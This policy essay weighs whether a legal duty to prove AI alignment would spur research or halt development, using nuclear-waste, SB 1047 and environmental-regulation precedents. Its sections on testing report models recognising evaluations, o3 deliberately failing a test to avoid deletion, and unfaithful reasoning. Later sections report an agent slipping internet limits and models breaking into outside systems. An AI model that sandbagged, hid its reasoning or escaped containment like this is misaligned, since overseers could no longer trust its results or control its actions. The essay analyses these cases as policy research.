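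### The chance that a misaligned system passes

A second calculation shows why the developer needs to know how often misaligned systems pass its test. If 100 of 1,000 AI systems are misaligned, a system picked at random has a 10% chance of being misaligned. Suppose all 900 aligned systems pass an alignment test. If one in ten misaligned systems also passes, 10 of the 910 systems that pass are misaligned, so a system that has passed has about a 1.1% chance of being misaligned. If every misaligned system passes, the chance stays at 10%.

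In general, if m is the chance of misalignment before the test and q is the chance that a misaligned system passes, the chance of misalignment after a pass is:

mq ÷ (mq + 1 − m)

| Chance that a misaligned system passes (q) | Chance that a system which passed is misaligned |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

The 10% starting figure is only an illustration, and people disagree widely about the right number. But a pass multiplies the odds of misalignment by q, whatever the odds were before. A pessimist and an optimist who agree on q will therefore agree on how strongly a pass counts as evidence, even if they still disagree about how likely the system is to be misaligned.

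Doctors estimate the equivalent figure for a medical test by giving it to people known to have the disease. Nobody has a collection of highly capable systems known to have become misaligned in ordinary training. Researchers have planted bad aims in models and tested whether auditors could find them, but this estimates q for planted aims, which may be easier or harder to detect than aims that arise by accident. To know q for a real system, a developer would need to understand what kinds of aims training produces and how a system with bad ones would act under test. Spending more on testing would not directly answer these questions about how AI systems work.

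Repeating the test does not help much either. If each test independently caught nine in ten misaligned systems, a second test would cut the 1.1% to about 0.1%. But suppose 50 of the 100 misaligned systems recognise tests and always behave well in them, and each test independently catches nine in ten of the others. After one test, 55 of the 955 systems that passed are misaligned, or 5.8%. A second test lowers the figure to 5.3%. Further tests can barely lower it, because those 50 systems pass them all.

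A misaligned system can pass every test without recognising that it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. No number of tests with the coin in its usual place would have revealed this fault. In a simple game it is fairly obvious what to move, but testers of a general-purpose system would have to guess which feature of their tests the system had learned to rely on.

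Training can make this worse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes another experiment, in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right without making it right more often. A developer under a legal deadline would probably keep adjusting its model until it passed, and some of those adjustments could raise q instead of removing the bad aim.

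### Models that recognise tests

In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues wrote that models could often detect when they were being evaluated, but that the effects had so far been benign. By early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models were more often distinguishing tests from real use and finding loopholes in tests. In July Singapore AISI reported that evaluation awareness had confounded some existing evaluations.

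Much of the evidence comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two of Apollo's findings. Apollo found that frontier models can reliably tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of real use. In a 2025 project with OpenAI, it gave the company's o3 model a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers in its reasoning, then deliberately submitted a failing set.

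This result weakens both the inability argument and any argument from good aims. An evaluator who saw only the score would have concluded that o3 was weak at chemistry. The note was artificial, and no developer is likely to announce such a penalty in a real examination. But a law that blocked the release of models with dangerous abilities would create a similar incentive, and models may learn about the law from their training data.

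The *International AI Safety Report 2026* prints samples of o3's reasoning from similar tests. In one, the model answered questions about a dangerous subject after learning that a high score might lead its developers to remove the ability. It reasoned that this might be a test of alignment and considered whether to sabotage its answers in order to get deployed. In the other, o3 received a checklist of unrealistic tasks and wrote in its reasoning that somebody might be checking whether it would falsely mark them complete.

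Apollo's experience with Claude 4.6 is a more serious problem for an alignment mandate. Singapore AISI, citing an Anthropic document, reports that the model commented on being tested so often that Apollo concluded its evaluations could not give reliable evidence about the model's alignment. In the calculation above, this means Apollo could not say how far q lay below 100%. Apollo did not conclude that Claude 4.6 was misaligned, and an aligned model might comment on tests just as often.

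Counting such remarks gives a rate of recognition, but that rate is not q, because a misaligned model might recognise a test and do nothing about it, or recognise one without writing that down. Models do not always report their reasoning faithfully. Some have explained an answer with a logical argument when they had used a hint, such as a pattern in which the correct option was always B. Penalising suspicious reasoning may teach a model to hide it. If the next model made fewer such remarks, testers could not easily tell whether the tests had become more convincing or the model had become less likely to disclose that it recognised them.

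A mandate could fund sensible responses to evaluation awareness. Testers can remove cues that give a test away, for example by using realistic files and tasks. They can also look in a model's internal workings for signs that it recognises a test. Some developers already use interpretability to supplement their alignment tests, but Singapore AISI considers it unclear how much these techniques add to simpler methods. A reliable way to tell that a model mistook a test for real use would be a large step towards estimating q, but nobody has one yet, and it would not help with failures like the coin.

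Instead of relying on tests, a developer could also release the system in stages, starting with a few users and watching what it does. Those users make real requests, so there is no test for the system to recognise. This works well for faults that show up often. But a system in limited release does not yet run power grids or cloud servers, or have permission to move money, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists such access and permissions among the main factors that would make a loss of control severe. A misaligned system that behaves well until it has such access would pass every earlier stage. Staged release is also hard to reconcile with a law that requires proof before any release.

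### Medicine and aviation certify without full theory

Advocates of a mandate can reply that regulators approve many things that nobody fully understands. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before anyone explained how it relieves pain. If regulators can approve a drug without a theory of how it works, perhaps they can certify an AI system without a theory of its aims.

The reply is right that certification does not need a full theory. But Bommasani and colleagues observe that medicine can rely on randomised trials and has stronger scientific foundations than AI, which lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. They call current evaluation techniques "nascent and ad hoc".

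A randomised trial can do without a theory of how the drug works because its patients resemble those who will take the drug later, and because the drug acts the same way outside the trial. Patients know they are in a trial, and their expectations can affect how they feel, so researchers give some of them a placebo and do not tell them which pill they had. AI testers attempt something similar when they remove cues that a model is being tested. Medical researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking patients to guess which pill they took. AI testers could ask a model whether it thought it was being tested, but they would be relying on the honesty they were trying to establish.

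Aircraft makers load a test wing well beyond what they expect in service. The metal responds the same way in the test rig as in flight, and engineers know which loads are more severe, so a wing that survives the worst one will survive the milder ones. AI testers have no comparable way to rank inputs by severity. A model that refuses a hundred elaborate attempts to misuse it may comply with an oddly phrased one that nobody tried. In one large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems, which had presumably passed their developers' own tests.

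Certified industries have encountered something like evaluation awareness before. In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the road, which worked because a car's emissions are easy to measure on any ordinary journey and the cheating happened all the time. An AI system that misbehaved in everyday use would be caught similarly, but one that misbehaved only when the stakes were high might behave well in all the everyday use its developer could measure.

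Other industries rely on theory when trials cannot cover the dangerous case. Bommasani and colleagues point out that people can predict a nuclear weapon would do extensive harm without watching one explode. Miotti uses reactors as his model for AI because American regulators cap the increase in cancer rates among people living near one at 0.1%. Reactor builders can work towards such a figure because they know how pumps, valves and fuel fail and can calculate how the failures combine.

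Singapore AISI describes research that might one day give AI quantitative bounds like those for jet engines and reactors, but says current methods cannot provide such strong assurance about frontier systems. Mathematical proof is more promising for the ordinary software around a model, such as the code that confines it to a restricted environment. Such a proof would be good evidence that the model was contained, but it would not show what the model would do if someone let it out.

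## The view that a mandate ahead of the science works as a halt

If nobody can prove that a system is aligned, a law that requires this proof before developers proceed will stop them. This is why some people support a mandate and others oppose it. Both groups expect the law to stop developers long before it produces any new methods.

Such a mandate won't necessarily cause a halt. Officials may give way, as they did when they suspended car emissions deadlines, or they may accept weaker evidence than the statute seems to demand. Much depends on who must be satisfied with the evidence and on what a developer may do in the meantime.

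### People who want the halt

Miotti would set two limits on the computing power used to train a system. Companies could train freely below the lower limit. Between the two, a company would have to convince a regulator that its system keeps the risk of human extinction acceptably low. Miotti gives examples of the evidence a company might offer, but nobody knows how to supply it. Above the upper limit, companies could not train systems however good their evidence, and only a new international laboratory, which he calls MAGIC, could build them.

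Miotti suggests an upper limit of 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. In April 2024 the sponsor of a Californian AI bill put the largest models at about 10²⁵, ten times that limit. The limit would therefore have stopped the leading companies at once, as Miotti intends, because he wants to end the race between them.

Miotti also answers the objection that a halt would stop the research that might end it. MAGIC would keep studying how to control powerful systems and how to show that they are safe. It could build them once its researchers and world leaders had compelling evidence of their safety. This plan moves the search for a proof from companies to governments, so it depends on governments agreeing to pay for the work. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the 2023 summit, but they did not.

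The Superintelligence Statement, which the Future of Life Institute published on 22 October 2025, is shorter and has far more supporters. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. According to the Center for AI Safety, more than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, as a signatory. One signatory explained in Asia Times that they wanted a global ban, not a temporary pause.

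Under the Statement, a developer with an excellent safety case would still have to wait until scientists in general agreed. It does not specify who would decide when they had. It also requires public support, a condition no experiment could meet. The same institute has proposed binding standards that would push companies to innovate. The two requests are compatible if the standards apply to ordinary AI products and the ban applies only to superintelligence, but they rest on different expectations of what a legal barrier does.

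### California's "positive safety determination"

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the most powerful AI models, meaning those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others of similar ability. Its early versions centered on a "positive safety determination", which a developer could make only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for changes people might make to the model after training.

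The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the hazards as weapons that cause mass casualties, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that do at least $500 million of damage, conduct by the model itself that does as much damage and would be a crime if a human did it, and threats of similar severity. The determination was thus a form of the inability argument.

The developer had to consider the question before training began, and had to certify any positive answer under penalty of perjury. A group of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce said this created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to rule out a hazard before training the model but could only rule it out by training and testing the model. The group wanted the state to wait until the federal AI Safety Institute had finished its work on standards.

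The committee replied that the associations had misread the bill, which required a developer to determine *whether* it could make a positive determination. The committee expected that most developers could not make one before training. Those developers could still train the model if they protected it against theft, built in a way to shut it down, and wrote and followed a safety protocol. After training, they had to test the model and consider again whether they could make a positive determination. If they still could not, they could release the model with reasonable safeguards in place.

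The text supports the committee. The 8 April version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) does contain a stopping point, but in a different clause, which would have barred a developer from starting training, or releasing the model widely, if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained. The developer would have made that judgement first. The Attorney General could have challenged it in court, but could have obtained an order against the developer only after harm or an imminent threat to public safety. So a developer that failed to show its model was safe would have had more duties, but would usually have been free to continue.

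Another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, objected that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm" and many inconceivable ones. That objection still holds after this correction. It is close to Barnett and Thiergart's point that nobody can check whether a list of routes to harm is complete. Someone who signs under penalty of perjury that a model has no hazardous capability would be right to worry that a route had been missed.

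Legislators weakened the clause and then dropped it. In a later draft, the California Legislature renamed it a "limited duty exemption" and asked developers to provide "reasonable assurance" instead of ruling out a possibility. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1047* proposed removing the exemption. According to the blogger thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, developers in the late versions owed a duty of reasonable care, and the state could fine them only if a breach caused or materially enabled a critical harm.

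Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Foley & Lardner (2024), a law firm, reports that he highlighted concerns about which models it covered. The safety determination had already been removed from the bill, so the veto is weak evidence about whether a duty of proof could become law. The amendments are better evidence, because opponents attacked that clause as a halt, although it was not one, and the bill's sponsor retreated to a standard that courts already apply to ordinary carelessness.

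### Fifty years of waiting for nuclear waste disposal

California does have a 1976 law on nuclear power that makes an activity wait for a technology. Reactors produce spent fuel that stays dangerously radioactive for thousands of years, and in the 1970s the United States had nowhere to put it permanently. Utilities kept it in pools of water beside the reactors. They had built the pools for short-term storage because they expected to reprocess the fuel, but that did not happen.

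California already required utilities to obtain a certificate from its Energy Commission before building a power plant. Under the 1976 amendments, the commission may not certify a new nuclear plant until it finds "a demonstrated technology or means for the disposal of high-level nuclear waste". The state's Public Resources Code also requires federal approval of the technology. The commission must then report its finding to the legislature, which has 100 legislative days to reject it. The law exempted two reactors at Diablo Canyon and two at San Onofre, which were already under way.

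The law did not require anyone to invent anything, and the utilities could not meet the condition themselves because the federal government controls the development and licensing of waste disposal. A utility that wanted to build could only lobby the federal government and wait.

Pacific Gas & Electric and Southern California Edison sued in 1978, arguing that federal nuclear law overrode the state's. The trial judge agreed, but an appeals court did not. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices voted to uphold the ban.

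The utilities made three arguments:

- Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety. The Court agreed, but it accepted California's explanation that its purpose was economic. Without permanent disposal, storage might run out and force reactors to close, which would make nuclear power an expensive gamble. States had always decided whether a power plant was worth building.
- The federal nuclear regulator had decided to keep licensing reactors while the waste problem remained open. The Court answered that a federal licence permits a utility to build and does not oblige it to. The regulator's job was to make sure plants were safe, and a safe plant can still be a bad investment.
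- The ban frustrated Congress's aim of developing nuclear power. The Court held that Congress had not wanted this "at all costs".

The first answer would be hard to use for an AI law, since a duty to prove alignment would obviously be about safety. It might not be needed, because Congress has not reserved AI safety to the federal government as it did nuclear safety.

The case also shows how early such a condition takes effect. A new plant needed 12 to 14 years of planning, and Pacific Gas & Electric had spent at least $10 million before it filed its first notice with the state. The trial judge found that the law had made further investment "an unreasonable risk". A company can give up simply because it doubts it will get a certificate. A developer would face the same calculation when deciding whether to spend billions on training a model that it might never be allowed to release.

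The condition remains unmet. According to the California State Assembly's *AB 2647 (Calderon)* (2026), an analysis prepared for legislators, the commission has never found that anyone has demonstrated a disposal technology, and no utility has proposed a new nuclear plant in the state since the ban. The ban may not be the only reason, since utilities in other states also stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, and Diablo Canyon, California's last operating nuclear plant, loses more than $100 million a year.

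#### Did the ban speed up waste science?

There is little sign that California's nuclear moratorium hastened a solution for nuclear waste. Federal law required the government to begin collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but no regulator has licensed a repository for power plant fuel there or anywhere else in the country. Californian electricity customers have paid billions of dollars towards one. Sierra Daily News' *Committee to Bridge the Gap Supports California Nuclear Moratorium* carries an April 2026 statement by Haakon Williams, who runs the committee, that after fifty years the country was "no closer" to a responsible solution.

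Williams offers this as a reason to keep the ban. It is also evidence against the idea that a ban brings the missing technology closer, but weak evidence, because one state was putting indirect pressure on a federal programme that already had its own deadline and funding from nuclear utilities across the country. Existing reactors were filling their pools whatever California did, and the utilities responded by enlarging their storage. Nobody can observe how waste research would have gone without the ban, but it is hard to believe it would have gone very differently.

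The Assembly's analysts blame the delay on technical and legal challenges, poor management, licensing delays and rising costs. A better understanding of rock and radiation would have removed only some of these. California's condition required both the technology and federal approval of it, and the lack of either could keep the ban in place. The Superintelligence Statement has the same structure, with public support in place of federal approval.

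Unlike the nuclear ban, an alignment mandate would stop the companies best placed to do the missing research, and they would have a strong reason to do it. That makes forcing more plausible for AI than it ever was for nuclear waste. But the Californian law is a close precedent for a halt, because it stopped new nuclear plants until the waste question was answered, and that question has stayed open for fifty years.

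#### What may end the ban

Lawmakers have recently tried to get around the condition. AB 305, a 2025 bill, would exempt small modular reactors, and LegiList's *AB 305* still listed it as in committee in February 2026. That month Lisa Calderon, a Democrat in the Assembly, filed AB 2647, which would have exempted any reactor whose design the federal regulator had licensed (Davis Vanguard, 2026). Nuclear News' *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium* (2026) judged that the bill would effectively end the ban, but legislators cut it down to a study days before its first committee hearing.

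The Assembly passed the final version by 71 votes to 1, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The text (GovBuddy, *AB 2647*, 2026) gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess whether new reactors could help the state reach its goal of carbon-free electricity by 2045. The commission must also recommend changes to the 1976 conditions. The ban remains in force until the legislature acts on them.

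California is reconsidering its ban on new nuclear plants even though nobody has solved the waste problem. Penn (2026), in *Why California Is Reconsidering Its Decision to Shun Nuclear Power*, reports that lawmakers have become much less worried about storing spent fuel and more worried about clean electricity. In the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California's fusion industry* (2026), Calderon similarly describes the 1976 choice as one that suited "the technologies and needs of that era". If the ban ends soon, it will probably be because the state wants the electricity. A halt on AI could end the same way, because a legislature would find it harder to keep waiting for a proof as the forbidden systems came to look more valuable.

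### Companies that promise to stop

AI companies have made similar promises to themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. Miotti noted at the time that Anthropic admitted it did not yet know which safeguards its most advanced future systems would need. The company had therefore promised to stop if a problem remained unsolved, much as California had, but it alone would judge whether the problem was solved. Miotti also complained that such policies allowed a company to break its own rules if it feared that a competitor was more dangerous.

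In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause if safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This fits the under-investment argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation charges more broadly that all three leading developers walked back or worked around their own safety commitments over two years, and that no outside standard prevented them. In August, however, Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks after its models had broken into the systems of outside organisations during tests.

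OpenAI went further in September, with no law requiring it. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026), reports that the company would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. Days later, news came that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

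That condition was much easier to meet than a proof of alignment. OpenAI needed only to be confident in its own containment safeguards and did not have to convince anybody else. An earlier pause that summer had lasted only weeks. A company can end such a halt whenever it likes, so the pause is poor evidence of how long a legal one would last. It does show that a leading developer can stop its most valuable work at short notice, which is some evidence against the claim that a halt is impossible.

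A statute would remove one of the pressures that led Anthropic to change its policy, because it would bind domestic rivals too. It would not bind developers abroad, which is why Miotti wants a global cap and the Statement's signatories want a global ban. California's utilities could buy electricity from other states while they waited, and a country that stopped training advanced AI might similarly buy it from abroad, with no say in how safe it was.

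### A cost or the purpose

People can accept the account above of how a mandate would work and still disagree about whether to pass one. Independent Institute's *Ensuring Power Reliability in California* (2026), a think-tank paper, treats the nuclear ban as harmful to the state's electricity supply. Williams thinks the ban serves its purpose as long as there is nowhere to put the waste. The people who complained of a catch-22 in SB 1047 would presumably see a halt on AI as a harm, and Miotti would see it as the mandate's purpose.

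A rough calculation helps to locate the disagreement. Suppose that proceeding with advanced AI brings benefits worth b a year, and that without a proof of alignment there is a chance p of a catastrophe costing L. Suppose also that, in each year of a halt, there is a chance s that researchers find the proof. The average wait is then 1/s years, and the halt costs b/s in lost benefits. If it prevents the catastrophe, it is worth having when:

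p × L > b ÷ s

Suppose the catastrophe would be as bad as losing 1,000 years of benefits. If s is 10%, the average wait is ten years and the halt is worthwhile when p is above 1%. If s is 2%, the average wait is fifty years, about as long as California has waited so far, and the halt is worthwhile only when p is above 5%. Two people who agree about the danger can therefore disagree about the halt because one expects the science to take much longer.

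People who fear extinction set L so high that almost any p justifies waiting, and the length of the wait hardly matters to them. They see the halt as the purpose of the law and would welcome a proof as a reason to end it. People who doubt the danger, or who expect AI to cure diseases in the meantime, care a great deal about s. They also point out that a halt might lower s, since researchers would have no advanced systems to study. Supporters of a halt can answer that researchers would have more time without a race. Nobody has good evidence about which effect is larger. The calculation also assumes that the halt holds everywhere.

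A legislator who regards the halt as a drawback will want the law to include an expiry date, or a power to grant waivers if the science is slow. California's nuclear law has neither, so the legislature would have to amend it to end the wait early. Under Miotti's plan, his laboratory would keep revising the limit on computing and could make it stricter during the wait, because new methods let developers build more powerful systems with the same amount of computing.

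## Ashford's ten regulations: what industry did and what already existed

Ashford and colleagues, who worked at an MIT centre for technology policy, reviewed ten American rules issued after 1970 under five health and environmental statutes. They graded how stringent each rule was and how inventive the industry's response was, which helps show when firms invented a way to comply and when they bought one.

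For an alignment mandate, what the firms already had when each rule arrived matters more. Ashford and colleagues did not study this separately, but their case histories often mention it in passing, and the last column of the table collects those mentions. The grades are also theirs, as reprinted in Ashford (1993), *Understanding Technological Responses of Industrial Firms to Environmental Problems*. "Feasibility doubted" marks the four standards for which there was substantial doubt, when regulators proposed them, that industry could meet them.

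| Rule | Stringency | Industry's response | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCBs in electrical equipment | Very stringent, feasibility doubted | Radical new products, incremental process changes | Firms were already looking for substitutes; not stated whether the eventual fluids existed |
| CFCs in aerosol cans | Very stringent, feasibility doubted | Radical process change, incremental new product | Not stated |
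| Mercury in paint | Very stringent | Diffusion | Suitable organic compounds |
| Lead in paint | Very stringent | Diffusion | Substitutes that paint makers already used |
| Lead in petrol | Very stringent | Incremental new product | A manganese additive and the basic refining processes; not stated for the new catalysts |
| Mercury from chloralkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda | Stringent | Incremental process changes, diffusion | Air-cleaning devices and the idea behind one water treatment; not stated for the other water measure |
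| Lead in workplace air | Very stringent, feasibility doubted | Radical new products and processes, diffusion | Ventilation, and a new battery design in development; not stated for the new smelting processes |
| Vinyl chloride | Very stringent, feasibility doubted | Incremental process changes, diffusion | Leak detectors and better seals; the innovations were "accelerated", but not stated how far along they were |
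| Cotton dust | Very stringent | Diffusion | Textile machinery, mostly from the 1960s |
| Asbestos in workplace air | Mildly stringent | Diffusion | Pollution-control equipment |

### Rules that firms met with existing technology

Paint makers had the easiest time complying. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned mercury compounds from oil-based paint in 1976, paint makers switched to organic compounds that were already available, after some work on the formulas. To remove lead from the chemicals that help paint dry, they left it out and added more of the calcium, zinc and zirconium already in the mixture. The new paints were slightly worse, as the mercury-free ones were less durable and the lead-free driers worked poorly in cold, damp weather.

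The cotton dust standard shows that a rule can be very stringent and still force no invention. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wanted its limits to take effect in 1978, but court challenges delayed them until 1984. Textile mills complied by replacing hand feeding with automatic equipment and shuttle looms with shuttleless ones, using machines that manufacturers had mostly developed in the 1960s. The new machines made less dust but were more easily damaged by it, so the mills had a business reason to keep the air clean. Ashford and colleagues find it convincing that the industry benefited overall.

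Ashford and colleagues use asbestos to show the effects of a weak rule. Most asbestos plants were at least thirty years old when OSHA set its first limit in 1972, and they complied by putting hoods over their machines and installing vacuum systems. Ashford and colleagues think a much lower limit would have pushed the industry to replace asbestos altogether. Sweden banned asbestos from many uses, and several substitutes came on the market there, many of them developed by American firms. This is some of the study's best support for a demanding AI mandate, because it suggests that a strict rule can bring substitutes into use where a mild one does not. A few American firms, such as makers of asbestos-reinforced plastics, developed substitutes under the mild limit. But most of the industry considered substitutes less versatile, and some, such as fibreglass, carried health risks.

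### Rules of doubtful feasibility

The PCB ban took effect in 1979, but pressure on firms began about ten years earlier. The government started checking food for PCBs in 1968, and Monsanto, the only American producer, restricted its sales in 1970. In 1976 it gave a year's notice that it would close its PCB plant. Makers of electrical equipment could have imported PCBs, but almost none did. Dow Corning and General Electric, which were already in the silicone business, independently developed a silicone fluid for transformers. Capacitor makers, in two cases working with chemical firms, developed four other fluids. These burned more easily than PCBs, so the makers added a pressure switch to prevent explosions.

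The 1978 ban on CFCs in aerosol cans led American Cyanamid, a chemical company that did not make CFCs, to develop a propellant based on carbon dioxide. It also led firms outside the chemical industry to develop a pump that needed no propellant and cost less than CFCs.

The rule on lead in workplace air was explicitly technology-forcing, and it led smelters to develop a one-step process for turning lead ore into metal. Battery makers sped up a change to smaller batteries with less lead. But OSHA had given the primary smelters ten years, and the other two industries five, to meet the limit through engineering, and workers could wear respirators in the meantime. The ten years had not run out when Ashford and colleagues published. One of the new processes did not fully meet the limit by engineering alone, and the rule required only "feasible" engineering controls. Counting this standard as met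 is therefore generous.

Regulators acted quickly after scientists identified vinyl chloride, a gas used to make PVC plastic, as a human carcinogen. Manufacturers fitted leak monitors and better seals, which already existed, and sped up three innovations, including automatic cleaning so that workers no longer had to open the reactors. Sealing the reactors also raised output because less material escaped.

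All three radical responses in the table came from the four rules whose feasibility people had doubted, while the other six rules produced at most incremental innovation. This favours the advocates of a mandate. But the study has the least information on what existed beforehand in these same cases. It doesn't record whether anyone had tried silicone in a transformer before 1968, or whether somebody already had a working pump for spray cans. Either technology might already have existed as a prototype without a market.

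### Who responded

Ashford and colleagues expect a young industry, whose products are still changing, to respond more inventively than a mature one with a standard product and expensive specialised plants. Monsanto fit the second description, and it withdrew and left others to replace PCBs. By this reasoning, the AI industry should respond inventively, because its products change every few months. But Ashford and colleagues add that their model does not describe where innovations come from, which is the main uncertainty about alignment.

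The pump and the silicone fluid also suggest that the solution may not come from the regulated companies. In AI, an outside firm might invent a better way of examining models, but it would need access to the developers' systems to test it. A closer equivalent of the pump would be a different kind of AI system whose aims are easier to check, which is roughly what Stuart Russell means by safety by construction. Nobody sells such a system that can do what today's leading models do.

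A rule can also produce an invention that nobody uses. When the EPA required lead-free petrol to protect catalytic converters, one response was a device that trapped the lead in a car's exhaust. The device worked, but let through enough lead to ruin the converter. ITIF (2011), a Washington think tank, calls compliance inventions with no commercial future "duds" and warns that radical innovation carries a higher risk of them. Engineers could measure how much lead got through the trap, but a regulator might accept an alignment method with a similar fault for years without noticing.

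### What the study claims

Ashford and colleagues mainly argue that stringency matters most. In a footnote, they say more carefully that a fairly high degree of stringency seems to be necessary for an innovative response, and that stringent rules tend to produce more innovative responses because they force new technology. They do not say stringency is sufficient, and very stringent rules on mercury paint, lead paint and cotton dust led only to the adoption of existing technology. Ashford and colleagues also find that rules about products tend to produce new products, while rules about pollution tend to change how factories work.

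Ashford et al. report that industry essentially complied with very stringent rules, even though it had often argued that compliance was doubtful or impossible. This is evidence against the claim that an AI mandate must fail because developers call it impossible.

Ashford and colleagues never state as a finding that mandates succeed only where a prototype exists, though the ten cases could suggest it. They say that in some cases the technology "may be lacking altogether" and that the rule must then stimulate research. They also count radical innovation among the responses a regulator might reasonably aim for.

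Ashford's other work fits the prototype reading even less well. In *Regulation and Technological Innovation in the Chemical Industry*, Ashford and Heaton (1983) observe that innovation often happens without prototypes, basic research or any formal research programme. But they warn that radical innovation can take a lot of time and money, so spreading known techniques is sometimes the better policy. Ashford and Hall (2018) go further in *Achieving Global Climate and Environmental Goals by Governmental Regulatory Targeting*, arguing that if governments set no targets beyond "reasonably foreseeable technology", existing firms will adapt slowly instead of giving way to better ones. They cite the silicone fluid that replaced Monsanto's PCBs as an example of a newcomer displacing an incumbent.

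The prototype reading therefore rests on details of the cases. The looms dated from the 1960s, the vinyl chloride rule only accelerated innovations, a battery design was already in progress, and a water treatment was based on an old idea. These details make it likely that most of the rules drew on something that already existed, but they cannot show that a rule needs a prototype to succeed. One well-documented success that started from nothing would disprove that claim, and the pump might be such a case.

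### A promising path: Hart's twelve conditions

Later research gives the prototype reading better support. Hart (2018) reviewed the literature in *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* and identified twelve conditions that make an inventive response more likely. One is that at least some firms must see a promising technical path that would make compliance cheaper. If they see none, he writes, they will respond in some way other than trying to innovate. He calls an industry with many such paths "target-rich".

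The table gives his reason for each condition and a rough judgement of whether a duty to prove alignment would satisfy it at the end of 2026.

| Condition | Why it helps | Duty to prove alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Firms expect compliance to be expensive | Otherwise they have no reason to look for something cheaper | Yes |
| Some firms see a promising technical path | Otherwise they fight the rule or cut back | Disputed |
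| Firms have money to spare | Looking for new technology is risky | Yes, for the leading developers |
| The industry is competitive, within limits | Monopolists need not innovate, and firms with tiny margins cannot afford to | Probably |
| Firms cannot easily move abroad | Moving avoids the rule | Uncertain |
| Higher authorities are unlikely to relax the rule | Otherwise firms lobby or sue | Doubtful if no developer can comply |
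| Enforcement is legitimate and credible | Weak enforcement rewards evasion | Difficult, since regulators cannot check the result |
| Government also supports research | Otherwise firms wait and copy each other | Possible |
| The rule sets a result and leaves the method open | Firms can try different approaches | Yes, but nobody can measure the result |
| Firms and regulators exchange information openly | Regulators can set a level that stretches firms without defeating them | Possible |
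| Regulators understand the industry | They can check what firms tell them | Weak at present |
| Firms expect the rule to become stricter | They invest early | Possible, with a phased statute |

Legislators can arrange several of these conditions when they write the statute, by funding research, hiring better-informed regulators and phasing in the requirements. But they cannot legislate a promising technical path. Hart advises policymakers to study the conditions they do not control before setting ambitious goals, and to set them when those conditions are favourable.

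A promising path is a weaker requirement than a prototype. When governments restricted CFCs in air conditioners, manufacturers innovated partly because they believed they could develop new compounds to drop into existing machines. They knew what the compounds had to do, though they did not yet have them. Some AI researchers are similarly hopeful about reading a model's aims from its internal workings. That might be enough to make their companies invest, since Hart only requires that some firms see a path, and firms can be wrong about whether it will work.

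Hart says that no single condition or combination of conditions is a "magic bullet". ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?*, the published summary of his review, adds that the literature does not suggest all twelve must be present. So the lack of a promising path would not prove that a mandate must fail, although it is hard to see how the other eleven conditions would make up for it.

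Hart's talk slides, *Environmental Regulation and Technological Innovation* (2018), list four ways a firm can respond to a rule: resist it, reduce the regulated activity, apply existing technology, or innovate. If no existing technology will do and the firm sees no way to innovate, it can only resist or cut back. For an AI developer, that means lobbying against the law, halting the work, or moving it elsewhere. Hart studied only environmental rules, drawing mainly on American experience, but says his findings may extend to health and safety rules. The statistical evidence is also inconsistent, and he cites a review of more than 2,000 estimates of how environmental rules affect competitiveness that disagree even on whether the effect is good or bad.

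### When firms expect the rule to give way

Ashford and colleagues thought a standard could be too strict, because firms that expect massive non-compliance may also expect legislators to extend the deadline, and so have less reason to innovate. This happened to some extent with water pollution. Nearly 15% of industrial plants missed a 1977 deadline, including 46% of iron and steel plants, although the law required only the best practicable technology then available. Industry lobbied for more time, and Congress amended the law that year. A firm that had spent heavily to comply on time would have gained little over firms that had not. A federal court had raised the same concern about car makers in 1973, worrying that relaxing a deadline would penalise whichever company was ahead.

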